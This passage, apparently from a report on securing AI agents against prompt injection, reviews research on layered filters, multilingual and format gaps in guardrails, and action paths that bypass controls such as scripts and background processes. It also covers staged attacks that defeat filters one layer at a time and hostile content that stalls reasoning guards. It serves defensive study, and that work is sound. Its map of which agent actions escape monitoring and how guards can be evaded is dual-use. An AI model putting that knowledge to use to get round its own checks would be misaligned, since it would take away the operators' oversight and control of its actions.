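Even for one model, different tests can give very different rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, about a tenth of the single-attempt rate in the coding test. To count as a success in the competition, an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and participants could try weak ideas as well as good ones. Successes grew steadily with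 attempts for every model, so the attackers were not running out of ideas when the competition ended.

Finally, test scores should be reported with a date. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and current models, because fixed benchmarks keep testing old attacks on old models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since held more rounds, including in April, June, July and August 2026.

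## Where do layered filters fail?

How to fix a firewall depends on why attacks get past it. A more accurate filter sometimes helps, but not when the agent acts through a route that no filter covers, or when a filter is so slow that the agent has to continue without a verdict.

### Text that the model understands better than the filter

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because they have to check every message quickly. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, head of the security firm Mindgard, explains that developers typically train filters on narrow, curated datasets, while large models learn from a far wider range of text. The model may therefore be fluent in a language that the filter barely handles. The two may also process characters differently, so the filter discards text that the model can still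 read.

LlamaFirewall blocked only about half of 100 injections when the Turkish online retailer Trendyol tested it in 2025, according to Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025).

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that a layered defence for AI tutors let through 25.1% of attacks in English and 73.5% in Brazilian Portuguese. The first layer, which matches text against fixed patterns, had no rule for 34% of the Portuguese attack patterns. That part of the gap is easy to close by writing the missing rules.

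Translating a guardrail's policy can also change its judgments. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three guardrails on three models' answers to 30 questions about asylum, written in English and Farsi. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once against an English policy and once against a Farsi translation of it. Glider's two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36–53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10–21% of cases. FlowJudge's scores differed by two points in at most 3.3% of cases, but it rated most answers highly, so it may have been lenient in both languages. The researchers ran Glider only once, so some of its variation may be random.

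Models' own refusals also vary across languages without a simple pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. Developers therefore can't assume that English is safest, and have to test every language likely to appear in user messages or incoming emails.

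A filter can also miss an attack in one file format and catch it in another. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages with injections, most from live websites, and made a clean copy of each. They converted every page into the formats browser agents use, including HTML, Markdown (a simple text format) and the accessibility tree (an outline of the page originally meant for screen readers). One open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best text format, but 87.7% in at least one of the three text formats. Checking all three would triple the work and add false alarms. At a minimum, the filter should read the same format as the agent.

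### Normalising, translating, or using a better guard

The defence against disguised text that takes the least computation is normalising, which converts lookalike characters and encoded passages into plain text before the filter checks them. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that does this and then compares four versions of each input with 93 patterns. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), normalising added less than 0.5% to the processing time, though it can miss some lookalike characters. It can also remove evidence of an attack, because hidden characters are suspicious in themselves. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends checking both the original and the normalised text, and raising an alarm if normalising removed anything hidden. It also recommends testing whether the filter and the model treat unusual characters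 the same way.

*Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates everything into English first so that a single English filter is enough, but the translation may lose the attack. *HaloGuard 1.0* used language models to translate harmful requests for its training data, and the models typically refused 5–20% of them in each language. It also needed a second check to remove translations that had softened the request.

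HaloGuard processes 46 languages without translation. An earlier version had learned to treat any non-Latin script as a danger sign, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers corrected this by adding matched harmless examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) instead trains on only 13 widely used languages, chosen to represent a hundred.

A filter with poor language comprehension can be replaced with a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues tested how well this works. The recall figures below follow from their reported accuracy and false-positive rates because the test had equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

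| Detector | Format | Attacks caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| | Markdown | 96.7% | 15.1% |
| | Accessibility tree | 96.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 80.1% | 4.0% |
| | Markdown | 77.6% | 3.8% |
| | Accessibility tree | 77.4% | 4.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| | Markdown | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| | Accessibility tree | 91.9% | 5.8% |

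GPT-6 Astra caught nearly every attack but flagged about one clean page in seven, which would make a browser agent tiresome to use. BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. Chen and colleagues trained it on attacked pages paired with their clean copies, so it had to learn what the injection changes and couldn't rely on the page's topic. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of pages as the test, while the large models had only a prompt. Even so, BrowseSafe-Guard missed about twice as many attacks as GPT-6 Astra in Markdown and in the accessibility tree.

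A separate check can help even when it uses the agent's own model. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attacked pages and, in a separate test, asked each one whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it in the separate test, so detecting an attack is evidently easier than ignoring one during a task.

Garraghan advises testing a guardrail together with the actual model and application. Mindgard has a commercial interest in this, but such testing is the only way to find text that only the guardrail or only the model can read.

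### Actions that never reach a filter

A filter on the email tool checks every message the agent sends with that tool. If the agent can also run commands, it could send the same data with a short script, and the filter would not check it.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) set out to measure how much of an agent's activity a control covers. They list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, including a remote tool call, a shell command, a direct network connection, a handover to another agent, and a scheduled job. They also define eight set-ups, ranging from no control to one in the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles every file, process and network operation. Each combination of path and set-up has three main possible outcomes: the control checks the action, the action bypasses the control, or something outside the control, such as a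 network block, prevents the action.

To find out what a control really does, guardscope takes these steps:

1. It starts an agent program with the control in place and issues one action that the control must refuse. If the refusal fails, the test doesn't begin.
2. It replays a fixed list of 15 actions. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happens on the machine.
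4. The program compares the control's own log with the sensor's record. If an action took effect but the control made no decision about it, the action counts as bypassed. A refusal counts only if the sensor confirms that the action never happened.

The last step matters because a log can be wrong. A control that reports a refusal may have failed to stop the action.

The table below gives the coverage that Toyoda and colleagues derived for the main positions. A few more paths depend on how the developer connected the parts.

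| Position of the control | Paths checked, of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and 1 prevented | The content of each request |
| The agent program's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Policy engine inside the agent program | 5 | Argument values |
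| Operating system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Toyoda and colleagues place LlamaFirewall, FIDES and CaMeL in the fourth row, based on the systems' documentation. The systems' decisions, however good, cover only actions that pass through the agent program's dispatcher, the part that hands out tool calls.

Five paths bypass every filter placed outside the kernel. They are file or network operations that a tool performs directly, requests through a helper program on the same machine, scheduled jobs, background processes that outlive the tool call, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. Adding a second or third filter outside the kernel gives the developer more detail about the same actions but doesn't cover any of these five paths.

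The test runs included only four of the 15 paths, and their results matched the predictions. Together, the agent's permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight other actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. A kernel control could in principle check tool calls too, but ActPlane watches only certain operations. By these figures, adding ActPlane to the other two controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues report no run with that combination.

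Combining the two makes sense because each provides what the other lacks. A kernel control can record that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call or session was responsible. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs. An email to the manager and an email to a stranger may both appear at this level as a connection to the same mail server.

Removing a capability from an agent is often simpler than monitoring how the agent uses it. An email assistant that can't run code can't write a script, and blocking direct network access prevented both network actions in the test. Coding agents are harder to protect this way because they need to run commands and use files.

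Coverage is also necessary but not enough to stop an attack. Guardscope counts an action as checked even if the control wrongly allowed it, as auto mode did with the harmless-looking steps of Rehberger's attack.

### Layers that reveal which of them blocked a request

If two independent layers each let through one attempt in 100, about one in 10,000 should get past both. But if the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt, an attacker can defeat the layers one at a time, and a few hundred attempts may be enough.

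McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, found that such staged attacks succeeded on 71% of a set of harmful requests against a pipeline that had stopped every standard attack on that set, and that attacks prepared on a substitute pipeline still succeeded on 33%. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, make four recommendations:

- Make all refusals look alike, whether a filter or the model itself refused. The protected model can write the refusal even when a filter made the decision.
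- Run every stage even if an early one has already flagged the request, because a quick refusal reveals that an early layer was responsible.
- Keep the filters private. A developer should not release them, or close relatives of them, as open models or as a separate moderation service.
- Make the filters differ from anything an attacker can obtain, for instance by training them on private data.

The first two recommendations conflict with other goals. Running every stage takes more computation than stopping early, and a uniform refusal doesn't tell an honest user what to change. A developer could log the reasons internally and send the user only the standard refusal, but in a system like auto mode the agent needs the reason too.

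Anyone can download the code and classifiers of the standard version of LlamaFirewall, so a developer who uses it cannot keep them secret. The developer can still train a private variant or add a private layer.

McKenzie and colleagues tested chat pipelines, not agents, so their percentages don't apply to prompt injection. An attacker who plants text in an email usually never sees the assistant's reply, so they learn little from a refusal. The advice matters most against jailbreaks, where the attacker reads every answer. The pipeline still gave some protection, since the staged attacks succeeded less often against it than a standard attack did against the unprotected model.

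### A guard that takes too long

Stronger guards often reason before they decide, and the agent must wait while they do. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile content in the agent's environment can make a reasoning guard take up to 148 times as long as normal.

The first remedy is a time limit, but when no verdict arrives in time, the system has to either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Zhou and colleagues tested both rules with a web agent on ten shopping tasks, with a 30-second limit per check. When the system failed open, the agent completed six tasks under attack and five without an attack, but during one of the attacked tasks it submitted a payment that the guard had not reviewed. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker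 wins in both cases.

That is true when the system applies one rule to every action. If it instead requires a person's approval only for irreversible actions, such as payments, an attacker can still delay purchases but can't complete one without review.

The 30-second limit on each check can also be much shorter, since the guard normally needed about 1.3 seconds per step. If 34 checks all ran to the limit, a five-second limit would cut the total wait from 17 minutes to less than three. The developer should base the limit on how long ordinary checks take, leaving room for slow but legitimate ones.

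Capping the length of the guard's output has the same weakness as a time limit, since the guard may reach the cap before it gives a verdict. Using a more capable model as the guard doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models can reason even longer, because they follow instructions more faithfully, including those in the hostile text.

Filters with a fixed amount of output, such as PromptGuard 2 and the first stage of auto mode's classifier, avoid much of the risk because they can't get caught in long reasoning. Auto mode's second stage reasons, but it never receives tool results, which are the most direct route for hostile text.

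When several agents share one guard, a slow check on one agent also delays agents that have read nothing hostile. In one test, the other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds. Giving each agent its own queue and limit on the guard's time would confine most of the delay to the agent that read the hostile text.

### Harm that looks like ordinary business

Some actions are harmful only because of facts that a general filter doesn't have. The Mozilla.ai researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises an asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. This is standard advice for a traveller who has lost a passport, but it could lead to arrest or deportation for someone fleeing political persecution. A filter that checks for general hazards, such as violence or weapons, would not flag it.

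A policy written for one application can supply part of what is missing. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the ride-hailing company Uber uses in production. The guardrail checks each user request and each final reply against a description of what the agent is for. A language model drafts this description from the agent's code, tools and product requirements. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, observing real traffic without blocking anything, and Uber expands the description to cover legitimate requests that the draft left out.

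To measure the benefit, Pal and colleagues built a test of 2,180 messages for four kinds of assistant, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some of the hardest cases were sensible requests sent to the wrong assistant, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel. The same language model acted as the guard throughout.

| What the guard received | Out-of-scope messages caught | Messages wrongly approved, of those it should block |
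|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 57.3% | 25.0% |
| A list of permitted purposes | 83.3% | 9.9% |
| The same list, revised once | 93.5% | 4.7% |
| Only a list of forbidden purposes | 14.5% | 49.0% |

The first three versions wrongly blocked about 3.7% of harmless messages. Adding the list of forbidden purposes to the revised list raised that rate to 8.2% and lowered overall accuracy. Listing a banking assistant's intended purposes is manageable, but nobody can list everything it should not do.

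The test favours the list of permitted purposes because Pal and colleagues labelled the messages according to that list. They also revised the list after studying the guard's mistakes. In a separate comparison for a production agent, the deployed model approved 99–100% of legitimate requests, but it also approved 15% of a set of general attacks.

The guardrail doesn't inspect the actions between the request and the reply. In the Project X example, the user's request is in scope and the reply may look normal, so the theft could go unnoticed. An action can also be in scope but wrong, as when an accounts assistant, whose job is to pay suppliers, pays a fraudulent invoice.

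A policy needs facts about the particular payment to catch the fraud. Ordinary code can compare the account number on the invoice with the company's records and require a person's approval if the number has changed. Anthropic's update to auto mode similarly informs the classifier whether an upload's destination is public or private.

Without such facts, a guard model may guess. In the asylum test, the chatbots gave conflicting deadlines for appealing a rejected claim in Italy, some around 15 days and others around 30. A guardrail that could not look up the law still declared such an answer factual and fully compliant. The researchers recommend giving guardrails access to search, and writing policies that name the specific risks, include examples of safe and unsafe answers, and require the guard to report when it is uncertain.

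Guardrails need continual maintenance because each new tool or product feature changes what the agent should be allowed to do. An outdated policy will block legitimate requests, as over-tainting does. Uber therefore keeps revising its lists after deployment, using production traffic and simulated attacks.
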